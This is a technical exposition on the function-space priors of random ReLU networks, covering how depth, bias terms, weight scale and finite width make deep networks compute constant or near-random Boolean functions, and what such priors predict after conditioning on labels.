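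Gate networks also need far more depth than ReLU networks to become constant. With seven input bits, half of the gate networks are constant at about 140 hidden layers, compared with roughly 20 for very wide ReLU networks, by the estimate based on a shared number. With 100 bits, the gate model needs about 10^30 layers, while the upper bound of 89/L guarantees that at least half of ReLU networks are constant by 178 layers. Each gate layer copies 2^n separate rows at random, so it takes a great many layers for all the rows to agree by chance, whereas a ReLU layer pulls all the signals towards each other at once.

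The remaining non-constant functions also differ in their class counts, whose distribution is nearly flat in the gate model but peaks at both ends in ReLU networks. With seven bits, about 1.6 percent of the non-constant functions in the gate model are constant except on one input, compared with 13 percent in very deep ReLU networks. Fink suggests bringing the model closer to real neural networks by restricting the gates to threshold functions, which are perceptrons with a bias term. Such gates would often give neighbouring inputs the same output, so the restricted model could have the smoothness that the current model lacks.

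## How bias terms and weight scale change the effect of depth

Without bias terms, the share of random networks that compute non-constant functions shrinks roughly as 1/L with depth L, and the functions that remain non-constant get rougher. The effect of adding bias terms depends on the weight scale σ_w. If σ_w² is below 2, the non-constant share shrinks exponentially with depth, but the remaining functions stop getting rougher. If σ_w² is above 2, the network soon behaves almost as if it had no bias terms as depth increases.

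### Multiplying all the weights

In a network without bias terms, multiplying every weight by the same positive number λ never changes the Boolean function. Because ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z), the scaling multiplies the final output by λ^(L+1) and leaves its sign unchanged. This holds for every network, at any width and depth, so P(f) doesn't depend on σ_w. De Palma's group ran their bit-flip experiments with σ_w² = 2 and no bias terms, and any other weight scale would have given the same truth tables.

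In a network with bias terms, multiplying all the weights by λ leaves the function unchanged, up to a constant factor, only if the bias terms grow too, by a factor of λ in the first layer, λ² in the second and so on. Doubling all the weights therefore has the same effect, up to a constant factor, as keeping the weights and dividing the bias terms of layer l by 2^l. Large weights make the bias terms matter less, especially near the output, while small weights make them matter more than the input.

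### The share of the output that comes from the input

Let Q_l be the variance of a unit's signal h_l(x) in a very wide network, for an input x in {−1,1}^n. An appendix by De Palma and colleagues gives the recursion

Q₁ = σ_w² + σ_b²

Q_l = (σ_w²/2) Q_{l−1} + σ_b², for l = 2, …, L + 1.

ReLU again contributes the factor 1/2. Applying the recursion repeatedly gives

Q_{L+1} = σ_w² (σ_w²/2)^L + σ_b² [1 + σ_w²/2 + … + (σ_w²/2)^L].

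The first term is what remains of the input's contribution. The terms in the bracket come from the biases, in order from the output unit's to the first layer's.

Now take two inputs that are very close together. Both receive the same bias terms, which cancel when we subtract one signal from the other. The squared difference therefore changes by a factor of σ_w²/2 per layer, exactly like the input's contribution to the variance. Dividing by the total variance gives the slope of the whole network at c = 1, which is the factor by which the network multiplies a small gap 1 − c:

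slope = σ_w² (σ_w²/2)^L / Q_{L+1}

The slope is the share of the output's variance that still comes from the input. Without bias terms, it is 1 at every depth.

De Palma's theorem on the distance to the nearest input with a different output also holds with bias terms, but the distance grows by a factor of 1/√slope. With σ_w = σ_b = 1 and two hidden layers, the slope is 1/8, so for n = 10,000 the average distance rises from 13 flips to about 37. The expected average sensitivity falls by roughly the same factor, to about 0.64 √(n × slope), as long as L is small compared with √n.

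For inputs that are further apart, the correlation after each layer is a weighted average of the value that the map without bias terms would give, with weight (σ_w²/2) Q_{l−1}/Q_l, and 1, with weight σ_b²/Q_l. The second value is 1 because the bias terms are identical for both inputs.

### Small weights: exponential collapse

If σ_w² is below 2, the variance settles at σ_b²/(1 − σ_w²/2), and from then on each layer multiplies the slope by σ_w²/2. The gap between two close inputs shrinks exponentially, with a depth scale of −1/ln(σ_w²/2), which is 1.4 layers for σ_w² = 1 and about 100 for σ_w² = 1.98. *Dropout Universality* (2026) notes that the variance and the correlation have the same depth scale in ReLU networks, though they can differ in general.

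When σ_w = σ_b = 1, the variance is 2 at every layer, so the slope is exactly 2^−(L+1). With ten hidden layers, the input accounts for 1/2,048 of the output's variance.

The following table compares three weight scales for n = 100 and σ_b = 1. The figures come from applying the correlation recursion layer by layer and do not appear in the cited papers. Normalised sensitivity is again the ratio of averages.

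| Network | Slope, L = 10 | Average sensitivity, L = 0 | Average sensitivity, L = 10 | Average sensitivity, L = 100 | Normalised sensitivity, L = 10 | Normalised sensitivity, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | 1 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 32 | 75 |
| σ_w² = 3 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 28 | 68 |
| σ_w² = 2 | 0.15 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 24 | 45 |
| σ_w² = 1 | 0.0005 | 4.5 | 0.13 | 4 × 10^−15 | 19 | 19 |

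The last row differs from the others. Its average sensitivity falls by about 30 percent per layer and is practically zero at a hundred layers. Its normalised sensitivity starts at about 13, as it does without bias terms, but stops rising at about 19.

Bias terms shrink every gap by the same factor, while the kink in ReLU shrinks large gaps faster than small ones. With σ_w² = 1, the gaps become tiny within a few layers. The kink then has almost no effect, so the gaps keep their relative sizes in later layers.

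The non-constant functions of such a network are therefore about as smooth at a hundred layers as at ten. In this range, adding layers makes non-constant functions extremely rare, but it does not make them simpler or more random.

### A weight variance of exactly 2

At σ_w² = 2, the variance grows by σ_b² per layer and the slope is

slope = 2 / (2 + (L + 1) σ_b²).

The slope falls to one half when L + 1 = 2/σ_b². This takes one hidden layer if σ_b = 1 and 199 if σ_b = 0.1, so small bias terms make little difference at ordinary depths.

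At great depth, the bias terms halve the angle between any two inputs, whatever the value of σ_b. Since Q grows in proportion to L, the bias terms remove a fraction 1/L of each gap per layer, which is 1/(2L) of the angle. The kink removes another θ/(3π). An angle that falls in proportion to 1/L must lose 1/L of itself per layer, so the kink has to supply the other half. This gives θ/(3π) = 1/(2L), or

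θ ≈ 3π/(2L),

compared with 3π/L without bias terms. The chance of a non-constant function is proportional to this angle at great depth, so it is halved as well.

Normalised sensitivity still approaches n, but more slowly. With σ_b = 1, the non-constant functions approach random tables only once L is comparable to 2.8n, instead of 4.7√n.

### Large weights

Above 2, the variance of the signals grows by a factor of about σ_w²/2 per layer, while the variance of the bias terms stays the same. Each layer's bias terms matter less than those of the layer before, and the slope settles at

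slope → (σ_w² − 2) / (σ_w² − 2 + σ_b²).

For σ_w² = 3 and σ_b = 1, the slope approaches 1/2 and is within one percent of that limit after ten hidden layers. The first few layers make all the inputs somewhat more alike, and the later ones follow the map without bias terms. The angles therefore fall like 3π/L again, and at a hundred layers the σ_w² = 3 row of the table is close to the row without bias terms.

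### Why larger weights never drive inputs apart

In a ReLU network, large weights stretch the signals and the differences between them by the same factor, so they do not pull nearby inputs apart relative to the size of the signals. The slope of a single layer, (σ_w²/2) Q_{l−1}/Q_l, is at most 1 because Q_l = (σ_w²/2) Q_{l−1} + σ_b². In a tanh network, saturation limits the size of the signals, so large weights can stretch small differences relative to that size.

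*Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights* (2021) states that, with independent weights, any two signals become perfectly correlated at infinite depth for all values of σ_w and σ_b. To avoid this, it proposes starting training from negatively correlated weights, which allow a regime where inputs separate.

For smooth activation functions, the boundary between merging and separating is a curve in the plane of weight and bias scales. For ReLU, it is the single point σ_w² = 2, σ_b = 0. Hayou and colleagues call this point a "weak" edge of chaos because the variance there stays at the value set by the input instead of converging to a common limit. He initialisation, a standard method from 2015 for choosing the starting weights, uses these same values.

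For Boolean functions, however, every weight scale gives the same P(f) when σ_b = 0, so this point is no different from any other on that line. Small bias terms take hundreds of layers to have much effect when σ_w² = 2, but they lead to exponential collapse when σ_w² = 1, and reducing σ_b delays that collapse by only a few layers.

Hayou's group also plotted the outputs of random 20-layer ReLU networks on inputs from a square. The outputs were nearly constant with 300 units per layer and weight and bias scales in the exponential range. They varied much more with 100 units per layer, σ_w² = 2 and no bias terms. Each plot shows a single random draw, so the comparison is only illustrative.

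### Sampling networks with bias terms

Mingard and colleagues sampled perceptrons on {0,1}^7 with weights of variance 1 (σ_w² = 7 in the notation used so far) and bias terms of varying size. As σ_b increases from zero, P(T = 0) drops from 1/128 to 1/256, then rises and approaches 1/2.

The drop in P(T = 0) comes entirely from the all-zero input. Without a bias term, the output for that input is always 0. Even a tiny bias term makes it 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the outputs for all other inputs stay the same. Half of the networks that computed the constant 0 therefore now have T = 1, and half of those with T = 127 now compute the constant 1, which was impossible before. The two constants together still have probability 1/128, so constant functions have not become rarer.

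The later rise occurs because a perceptron on {0,1}^n outputs 0 everywhere when its bias term is negative and larger in size than the sum of its positive weights. The input that switches on exactly those weights gives the highest final number, so if that number is negative, all the others are too. For seven bits and weights of variance 1, P(T = 0) returns to 1/128 once σ_b reaches about 0.17. When σ_b is very large, the bias term is almost always larger in size than any sum of the weights, so its sign alone determines the function.

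On {−1,1}^7, a perceptron without a bias term always has T = 64. Mingard's group found that adding bias terms restores the preference for low entropy on these inputs too. With σ_b = σ_w, two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 1/2 before any hidden layer, the same as two random inputs under the 0/1 coding. The model with a shared number then predicts a roughly flat distribution of T.

In networks with hidden layers of 64 units, P(T = 0) also approaches 1/2 as σ_b increases. All of these runs used σ_w = 1, which puts networks with bias terms in the exponential range.

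The effect of bias terms depends on weight scale even at eight hidden layers. Under the shared-number model, about a quarter of very wide networks of this depth on {−1,1}^7 are constant without bias terms. With σ_b = 1, about half are constant for σ_w² = 2 and about 93 percent for σ_w² = 1. The bias terms in the samples at σ_w = 1 therefore have a larger effect than they would with He-scaled weights (σ_w² = 2).

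### Why the entropy theorem needs extra conditions

When the network has bias terms, Mingard's theorem that adding a layer never raises the average entropy requires σ_b > 1 or enough layers. This condition is needed because inputs can differ in length.

If all inputs have the same norm, as on {−1,1}^n, their signals have the same variance at every layer, and bias terms can only raise correlations towards 1. De Palma's appendix proves that no correlation falls from one layer to the next in this case, so the entropy theorem needs no condition on σ_b on {−1,1}^n.

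When inputs differ in length, bias terms can make the average entropy rise with depth. Take an input x of length √n and the input 3x, which points in the same direction. Without bias terms, they always get the same output. A bias term shifts the shorter signal proportionally more than the longer one, so the two signals no longer point in exactly the same direction. With σ_w² = 2 and σ_b = 0.1, the outputs differ in 1.5 percent of networks without hidden layers, 2.1 percent with one hidden layer and 2.6 percent with two. The entropy of a function on two inputs is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they agree, so the average entropy is the fraction of networks whose outputs differ.

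Adding enough layers removes the problem. If σ_w² is below 2, the variances of all inputs converge to the same value, so the signals end up equally long. If it is above 2, the bias terms become negligible.

However, the condition σ_b > 1 cannot be right for inputs of every size. Multiplying the inputs and the bias terms by 20 leaves every output unchanged, so the same rise in entropy occurs at σ_b = 2 for inputs 20 times as large. The printed proof drops the geometric mean of the two inputs' variances from a denominator, which makes the condition appear independent of input size. A correct condition must compare σ_b with the lengths of the inputs.

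### Complexity scores that ignore the constant part

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about depth in *Neural Redshift*. They found that random ReLU networks compute simple functions at every depth and weight magnitude they tried, and that the size of the bias terms does not affect complexity.

They studied networks that take two real inputs and return a real number, and evaluated each one on a 64 × 64 grid covering the square from −1 to 1 in both inputs. They drew the weights uniformly from a standard range multiplied by an adjustable factor α, and the bias terms uniformly between −1 and 1. Between hidden layers of equal width, this corresponds to σ_w = α and σ_b² = 1/3.

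They scored each function by its average frequency in a Fourier decomposition, which writes the function as a sum of waves, and by its average order in a similar decomposition into polynomials. They also rounded the outputs to ten levels and measured the Lempel–Ziv complexity of the resulting sequence.

For ReLU, the complexity scores were low and hardly varied between random networks. Changing depth or α made no visible difference, and neither did drawing the weights from Gaussian or long-tailed distributions. Complexity rose dramatically with both depth and α for tanh, sine and Gaussian-shaped activation functions, and slightly for smooth relatives of ReLU.

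At the default α = 1, the input's share of these ReLU networks' output variance falls exponentially with depth. Each additional hidden layer roughly halves it, so ten more layers cut it by a factor of about a thousand. Keeping only the sign of the output would make nearly all such networks constant, yet the scores stay flat.

The scores stay flat because they ignore the constant part of the output. The Lempel–Ziv score divides each function's own range into ten levels, so two functions with the same shape get the same score even if one varies by a thousandth and the other by a thousand. The Fourier score in the main text leaves out the constant term. A formula in the supplement includes it, but that version of the score should fall with depth at α = 1, which doesn't match the reported results.

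*Neural Redshift* therefore measures the shape of the remaining variation, much as normalised sensitivity does for Boolean functions. For σ_w² below 2, its flat scores agree with the theory, since the gaps between inputs keep their relative sizes. For larger weights, the theory predicts that the functions eventually get rougher, but Teney's group did not see this. Their grid may be too coarse to show it at the depths they tested. Neighbouring points are about 0.03 apart, and by the small-angle rule it takes roughly 300 layers to halve an angle of 0.03 between two inputs.

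Teney and colleagues also tested weight magnitudes that come from training. They trained networks with three layers of 64 units to reproduce a photograph from 40 percent of its pixels, then shuffled the trained weights within each layer. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps the long-tailed distribution of magnitudes that training produced. The ReLU networks returned to low complexity, while networks with tanh and similar activation functions kept some of the complexity gained in training. In ReLU networks, then, complexity depends on the precise arrangement of the weights, and larger weights alone do not produce it.

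*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) builds on these experiments and examines whether a preference for simple functions always helps.

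## Networks of finite width and networks with dead layers

Most of the results so far let the width N go to infinity while the depth L stays fixed. In a layer of finite width, averages over the units differ slightly from their infinite-width values, and these random errors accumulate from layer to layer. They start to matter when L is comparable to N. In much narrower networks, with N no larger than about log₂ L, whole layers are likely to output zero, so the network's output no longer depends on its input.

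### Random errors that add up

An average over N random units typically differs from its expected value by a fraction of order 1/√N. The variances of these errors add up over L layers to a total of order L/N, which is negligible only if the network is much wider than it is deep.

*The Neural Covariance SDE* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2022) studies the length of a single input's signal in random ReLU networks of width N, with σ_w² = 2 and no bias terms. Each layer multiplies the squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/N, so the logarithm of the squared length follows a random walk that drifts down by 5/(2N) per layer. When the depth L equals N, the squared length in a typical network is only 8 percent of the infinite-width value, but a few networks with very long signals keep the average equal to that value.

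Without bias terms, the length of a signal doesn't affect the sign of the output. The angle θ between two inputs' signals does, and it fluctuates in a similar way. Jakub and Nica found that, for small θ and large N, one layer lowers ln sin²θ by an average of

2θ/(3π) + 2/N, with a variance of about 8/N.

The term 2θ/(3π) is the infinite-width rule θ' ≈ θ − θ²/(3π) in logarithmic form. The other two numbers come from finite width.

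Jakub and Nica calculated them from the moments of pairs of correlated Gaussians after ReLU, but a shorter argument gives the same values. If two signals nearly coincide, the same K ≈ N/2 units are active for both. The squared length of the new signal is then proportional to a sum of K squared Gaussians. The difference between the two signals also has K Gaussian components, but only the part perpendicular to the signal contributes to the angle, and that part has K − 1. One layer therefore multiplies θ² by

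(sum of K − 1 squared Gaussians) / (sum of K squared Gaussians),

where the two sums are independent. The logarithm of a sum of K squared Gaussians has mean ln K − 1/K and variance 2/K, approximately. Subtracting gives a mean of −1/K = −2/N and a variance of 4/K = 8/N.

So ln θ falls by about θ/(3π) + 1/N per layer. The first term, which comes from the kink in ReLU, is larger while θ exceeds 3π/N. At infinite width θ is about 3π/L, so the two terms become equal at around L = N. Beyond that depth the typical angle shrinks exponentially, like exp(−L/N), instead of like 1/L.

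Li and colleagues note that when the layers differ in width, the sum of 1/N over all layers replaces L/N. One layer of ten units therefore adds as much to this sum as a hundred layers of a thousand units each.

### Simulated angles

Jakub and Nica fed two inputs 0.1 radians apart into 5,000 random networks with 256 units per layer and followed the angle θ between them through 30 layers. Under the infinite-width rule, 1/θ should grow from 10 to 10 + 30/(3π) ≈ 13.2, which gives θ ≈ 0.076 in every network. Including the 1/N term gives a typical angle of about 0.068.

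The two predictions are close because L/N is only 0.12, but the spread between networks is already large. The variance formula predicts that about two thirds of the networks end up with angles between 0.044 and 0.105, and that the angle is larger than it was at the input in nearly a fifth of all the networks. The simulated distributions did not differ significantly from Jakub and Nica's predictions at layer 1 or layer 30.

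Li and colleagues simulated 8,192 networks with depth L and width N both equal to 150, using two inputs with a starting correlation of 0.3. The correlations approached 1 clearly faster than infinite-width theory predicts. In *Differential Equation Scaling Limits of Shaped and Unshaped Neural Networks*, Li and Nica (2023) then derived a limit law for networks whose depth and width grow together. In this limit, L²(1 − c), where c is the correlation, follows a stochastic differential equation, the continuous version of a random walk with drift. Simulations with the same depth, width and starting correlation agree with it. The printed equation for L²(1 − c) has a sign error, but the one for its logarithm is correct and matches Jakub and Nica's mean and variance.

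In *Network Degeneracy as an Indicator of Training Performance*, Jakub and Nica (2023) compared infinite-width and finite-width predictions of the final angle for 45 network designs with 2 to 50 hidden layers. The infinite-width rule tended to predict larger angles.

### The average angle shrinks more slowly

For Boolean functions, the average angle matters more than the typical one, because the chance that two inputs get different outputs is the average of θ/π over random networks.

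The average angle falls much more slowly than the typical angle. In the small-angle argument, the random factor by which one layer multiplies θ has a mean of exactly 1, so finite-width fluctuations alone leave the average unchanged. A few networks with large angles make up for the many with tiny ones. The average falls only because of the kink, which removes about θ²/(3π) per layer. Fluctuations speed up this loss because the average of θ² is larger than the square of the average θ.

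Li and Nica's equation gives the size of the effect. Solving it for the average angle, with the help of a known identity for Brownian motion, yields a formula that does not appear in their paper. For two inputs that start well apart,

average θ ≈ (3π/L) · exp(−L/(4N)) · E[Z/sinh Z],

where Z is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance L/(2N). The table compares the average and the typical angle with the infinite-width value 3π/L.

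| L/N | Typical angle (geometric mean), share of 3π/L | Average angle, share of 3π/L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 97% |
| 1 | 50% | 72% |
| 4 | 5% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 5% |

For the simulation with L = N = 150, the infinite-width map gives an angle of 3.3 degrees. According to the table, the typical angle should be about 1.7 degrees and the average about 2.4 degrees.

Finite width therefore makes a network's outputs for two inputs agree more often, and its truth tables more lopsided, than in the infinite-width limit. The correction is modest until the network is several times deeper than it is wide. It is about 4 percent in the networks that Mingard and colleagues sampled, which had about eight hidden layers of 64 units each.

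### Layers that output only zeros

ReLU networks can also become constant in a way that has no counterpart at infinite width. Without bias terms, each unit's input is negative with probability 1/2, independently of the other units in its layer. A layer of N units is therefore silent on a given input, meaning that all its units output zero, with probability 2^−N. All later layers then output zero as well. Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018), in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, proved that the chance of this happening somewhere in L hidden layers is

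1 − (1 − 2^−N)^L.

| Width N | L = 10 | L = 50 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 48% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 4% | 18% | 98% |
| 16 | 0.02% | 0.08% | 1.5% |
| 64 | 5 × 10^−19 | 3 × 10^−18 | 5 × 10^−17 |

These figures are for a single input. A dead layer outputs zero on every input, which is less likely. Without bias terms, the first hidden layer cannot be dead on {−1,1}^n, because a unit with a negative preactivation on x has a positive one on −x. In deeper layers, different inputs produce such similar activations that a layer that outputs zero on one input usually outputs zero on all of them.

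In *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019) call a network "born dead" if it is constant before training. They proved that, at any fixed width, the probability that a network is born dead approaches 1 as depth grows, with or without bias terms. They also found a lower bound on this probability for networks with a single real number as input and no bias terms. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so they only had to consider two opposite inputs, such as 1 and −1. For width 4 and depth 50, their bounds put the probability between 93 and 96 percent. They checked the bounds with a million random networks for each combination of depth and width.

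Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, treated inputs of any dimension and proved that

(1 − 2^−N)^L ≤ Pr[no dead layer] ≤ (1 − 2^−(N² + N))^(L−1).

The lower bound on the probability that the network stays alive is the chance that one given input still produces a signal. The upper bound uses the fact that a layer after the first is dead if all its N² + N weights and biases are negative. The bounds are far apart, at 4 percent and 99.995 percent for N = 4 and L = 50.

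In their simulations, the probability approached the lower bound as depth increased. They ran 1,024 random data points through 1,024 networks for each of many widths up to 15 and depths up to 256. Their theoretical argument for this trend is weaker because it assumes that the spread of the signals, relative to their mean, shrinks exponentially with depth, and they report that their simulations did not show this.

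A width of log₂(L/δ) is enough to keep the probability that a network of L layers is dead below δ. For 1,000 layers and δ = 1 percent, that means 17 units per layer. Dead layers are therefore a problem only in extremely narrow networks, whereas the fluctuations in angles matter even in a network with 1,000 layers of 1,000 units.

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, argues that deep, narrow networks favour simple functions through a different mechanism from wide, shallow ones. The paper's main ReLU example is a network that dies as its depth goes to infinity. This happens at any fixed width, but with 64 units per layer it would take around 10^19 layers before one outputs all zeros for a given input. The network would become nearly constant long before that, because the angles between the hidden representations of different inputs shrink with depth.

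### A single active unit is enough

A layer can also make the Boolean function constant without being dead. Suppose only one unit is active, and it is the same unit for every input. All signals then point in the same direction and differ only in length. Without bias terms, each later unit has the same sign for all inputs, and so does the output.

Once the inputs are close enough to share their active units, this happens with probability N · 2^−N per layer, which is N times the probability of a dead layer. With N = 4, this probability is 25 percent, compared with 6 percent for a dead layer. Lu and colleagues don't count such networks as born dead, because the real-valued output still varies with the input. Their probabilities therefore understate how often a narrow network computes a constant Boolean function.

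### What happens when someone trains a dead network

Lu, Karniadakis and Su trained networks with nine hidden layers of two units each to reproduce |x|. A single hidden layer of two units can represent this function exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but about 90 percent of the training runs ended in a constant function. This is close to the 92 percent chance that, before training, at least one hidden layer of such a network outputs only zeros on a given input.

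A dead layer passes no gradient to its own weights or to those below it, so gradient-based training can change only the constant that the network outputs. In the experiments, networks trained on squared error converged to the mean of the target function and those trained on absolute error to its median, regardless of the optimiser.

Batch normalisation prevented the collapse, but dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, did not. Lu, Shin and colleagues proposed picking one parameter of each unit at random and drawing it from a distribution of positive numbers, which makes dead layers less likely but still possible. Rister and Rubin suggested flipping the signs of all parameters in any layer that silences more than half of the remaining data. Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, distinguish tentatively dead units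 from permanently dead ones, and call a network trainable if it has few enough permanently dead units for its task.

### Which constant a dead network computes

Without bias terms, dead layers break the symmetry between the two constant functions. A dead layer makes the final number exactly zero, and f(x) = 1 only when that number is above zero, so a dead network always computes the constant 0. With N = 4 and L = 50, a given input gets output 0 in about 98 percent of networks. These are the 96 percent in which some layer outputs only zeros for that input, plus half of the rest.

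The result at infinite depth depends on which limit is taken first. If the width N goes to infinity before the depth L, each of the two constant functions has probability 1/2 and the function-space entropy is one bit, as Mozeika and colleagues found. If N stays fixed while L goes to infinity, the constant function 0 has probability 1 and the entropy is zero. The networks that Mingard and colleagues sampled were wide enough that dead layers had no effect, which is why P(T = 0) levelled off at 1/2.

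Random bias terms restore the symmetry. The layers after a dead layer have their own bias terms, so the final number is the same for every input but generally not zero. If the last hidden layer is dead, the final number is the output unit's bias term. A Gaussian bias term with mean zero is equally likely to be positive or negative, so each constant again gets half of the probability.

Bias terms also change how often the signal from a given input dies out. They restart the signal after a silent layer, so the output equals the last bias term only when the last hidden layer is silent for that input. Lu, Karniadakis and Su give the probability of this as 2^−N, whatever the depth. The network can still be constant if an earlier layer is dead, because later layers cannot recover the differences between inputs that the dead layer removed.

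### Fixed width and unlimited depth

In *Deep limits and cut-off phenomena for neural networks*, Avelin and Karlsson (2021) study networks of fixed width using ergodic theory, which describes the long-run behaviour of repeated random operations. They look for distance measures under which no layer moves two signals further apart. In experiments with tanh networks one or two units wide, they find a "cut-off" depth at which the distribution of the signals rapidly approaches its long-run form, much as a deck of cards becomes well mixed after about seven shuffles.

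According to *Generalized Lyapunov exponents and aspects of the theory of deep learning* (2022), compositions of many random layers, including ReLU layers, come close to constant functions if no weight matrix can lengthen a vector. Standard random networks don't satisfy this condition, because a wide square matrix of Gaussian weights can lengthen some vectors by a factor of about 2σ_w, or 2.8 when σ_w² = 2. The theorem therefore covers only much smaller weights than those in common use.

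### Do the exceptions stay random?

In very wide and very deep networks without bias terms, independent noise scatters the exceptions of non-constant functions at random over the truth table. No published result shows whether this still holds when depth exceeds width. Li and Nica's limit law covers only two inputs at a time, but the claim is about all 2^n inputs together. Li, Nica and Roy give a joint law for any number of inputs, but only for activation functions that approach a straight line as the network grows.

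Within a single network, the noise cannot be fully independent across inputs. Once the hidden weights are fixed, the final number for every input is a weighted sum of the outputs of the same units. Seven input bits give 128 final numbers, but with 64 units these have at most 64 degrees of freedom. They could still look independent when averaged over the hidden weights.

Greater depth probably restricts them further. When all signals are close together, the same units are active for every input, and the later layers act on the differences between signals like a product of random matrices. Such products pull all vectors towards a common direction, which produces the 1/N term in the rate at which angles shrink. The differences should align at a similar rate. If the depth L is much larger than the width N, the signals would then lie almost on a straight line, and the output could split that line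 at only one point.

The functions might also be smoother than random tables. In a typical deep, narrow network, the angles between inputs soon become so small that the kink in ReLU no longer evens out the gaps between them, so inputs that started out close could stay relatively close.

This reasoning is heuristic and describes typical networks, but most non-constant functions come from unusual networks whose angles stayed large, where the kink acts for longer. To help settle the question, one could sample networks with, say, 100 layers of 20 units each, keep the non-constant functions, and compare their normalised sensitivity with that of much wider networks of the same depth.

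## What a prior dominated by constant functions predicts once labels are seen

Very deep random ReLU networks without bias terms nearly always compute constant functions, and their rare non-constant functions look like random tables. We can treat the random network as a Bayesian prior by drawing many networks, discarding every one that gets a training label wrong, and predicting with the rest. One training example of each class then rules out both constant functions, however probable they were. After that, the predictions depend only on how the prior divides its remaining probability among the non-constant functions.

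### How the constants cancel

Let S be a set of m labelled inputs, and let P(S) be the probability that a random network gets all m labels right. Bayes' rule gives

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits every label, and 0 otherwise.

Now let ε be the probability that a random network is not constant, and let Q(f) = P(f)/ε be the distribution over functions among the non-constant networks. If S contains both labels, only non-constant functions can fit it, so P(S) = ε Q(S), where Q(S) is the share of non-constant networks that fit. Hence

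P(f | S) = ε Q(f) / (ε Q(S)) = Q(f) / Q(S).

The factor ε cancels, so two priors with the same Q make the same predictions, even if one gives the constants half of the probability and the other gives them all but a billionth of it.

Until both labels have been seen, however, the constant functions dominate. In a very wide network with 1,000 layers and no bias terms, if three inputs have the label 0, an unseen input gets output 1 with a probability of about 0.1 percent. If a fourth input has the label 1, this probability rises to 27 percent for every unseen input. These figures come from a calculation from the deep limit that does not appear in the cited papers.

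A training set can also miss the rarer class. If a function of seven bits equals 1 on only four inputs, a random half of its truth table contains none of those four about 6 percent of the time, and the constant function 0 then fits the training set perfectly.

### Regression with a shared value and noise

The 27 percent in this example is close to the share of training labels that were 1. Gaussian regression shows why. It treats the labels, written as +1 and −1, as the values of the final numbers z(x), which is stricter than requiring only the right signs but gives a simple formula. The prediction for an unseen input is kᵀK⁻¹y, where y is the vector of labels, K is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, and k is the vector of covariances between the unseen input and the training inputs.

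At great depth, z(x) is one shared value plus independent noise, so any two different inputs have covariance 1 − d, where d is small. Every entry of k is then 1 − d, and every row of K adds up to m(1 − d) + d. The prediction becomes

(1 − d) × (sum of the labels) / (m(1 − d) + d),

which approaches the average training label as d goes to zero. With three labels of +1 and one of −1, the average is 0.5. At 100 layers, d is about 0.0036 for inputs that start out perpendicular, and the formula gives 0.4995. The regression still reproduces all four training labels exactly, so it has memorised the examples and learned nothing else from them except the average.

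Conditioning on the signs alone gives almost the same result. When the training labels are three ones and a zero, each unseen input gets output 1 with probability 73 percent, compared with the 75 percent share of ones in the training labels.

Real networks have finite depth, so some similarity between inputs survives. The next table uses the same four labels with 100 input bits and assumes the four training inputs are perpendicular to one another. It gives the predictions for an unseen input one bit away from the example labelled −1 and for another perpendicular to all four examples. The figures come from the infinite-width correlation map.

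| Hidden layers L | No bias terms, neighbour of the −1 example | No bias terms, perpendicular input | σ_w² = 1 and σ_b = 1, neighbour of the −1 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.98 | 0 | −0.97 |
| 10 | −0.85 | 0.48 | −0.95 |
| 100 | −0.16 | 0.50 | −0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.95 |

Without bias terms, the prediction for an input that differs in a single bit from a training example drifts towards the average label as depth increases, and changes sign at around 150 layers. Beyond that depth, the regression gives the wrong answer for this input.

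With bias terms and σ_w² = 1, the prediction hardly changes, even though this network is far more likely to be constant. Its gaps between inputs decrease exponentially but keep their relative sizes, so Q stays nearly the same while ε shrinks toward zero. The probability of a constant function is therefore a poor guide to what the prior predicts. This result assumes exact arithmetic, because at 100 layers the gaps are around 10^−32, too small to recover from correlations stored with the usual 16 digits.

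### Evidence that a simple prior helps

A prior that favours simple functions should help when the target is simple. Testing this requires varying the prior while keeping the rest of the network fixed, which is hard with ReLU. Mingard, Rees and colleagues used tanh networks instead in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025, the published version of their 2023 preprint). Raising σ_w takes a tanh network from the ordered regime, where inputs merge, to the chaotic regime, where they separate.

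Their networks had seven input bits and ten layers of 40 units, with σ_w between 1 and 8. They estimated each prior from 10^8 random draws. For each target function, they then trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fit every training label, and measured the error on the other 64.

With σ_w = 1, the networks predicted simple targets well. With σ_w = 8, they did much worse on the same targets. Networks with either setting did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among all functions that fit the data did no better than chance on any target. When the networks erred, those with σ_w = 1 usually learned a function simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 usually learned a more complex one.

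The difference is so large because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. About 2^C functions have complexity C. With σ_w = 1, the probability of a single function falls roughly like 2^−C, which cancels this growth and leaves every level of complexity about equally likely. With σ_w = 8, the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but that doesn't make up for how few of them there are, so most of the probability goes to complex functions.

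Mingard and colleagues also predicted the results of training from the prior. A function that is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − e)^m. They averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions they found at each level of complexity, then multiplied it by the prior probability of that level. The resulting distributions matched the main features of those from trained networks for several targets and training-set sizes.

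The match is impressive for such a crude method. The formula (1 − e)^m assumes the examples are drawn with replacement, but the networks were trained on 64 different inputs out of 128. For a function with ten errors, this assumption overestimates the probability of a perfect fit by a factor of about eight. The method also predicts only the complexity of the learned function, not its output on each input.

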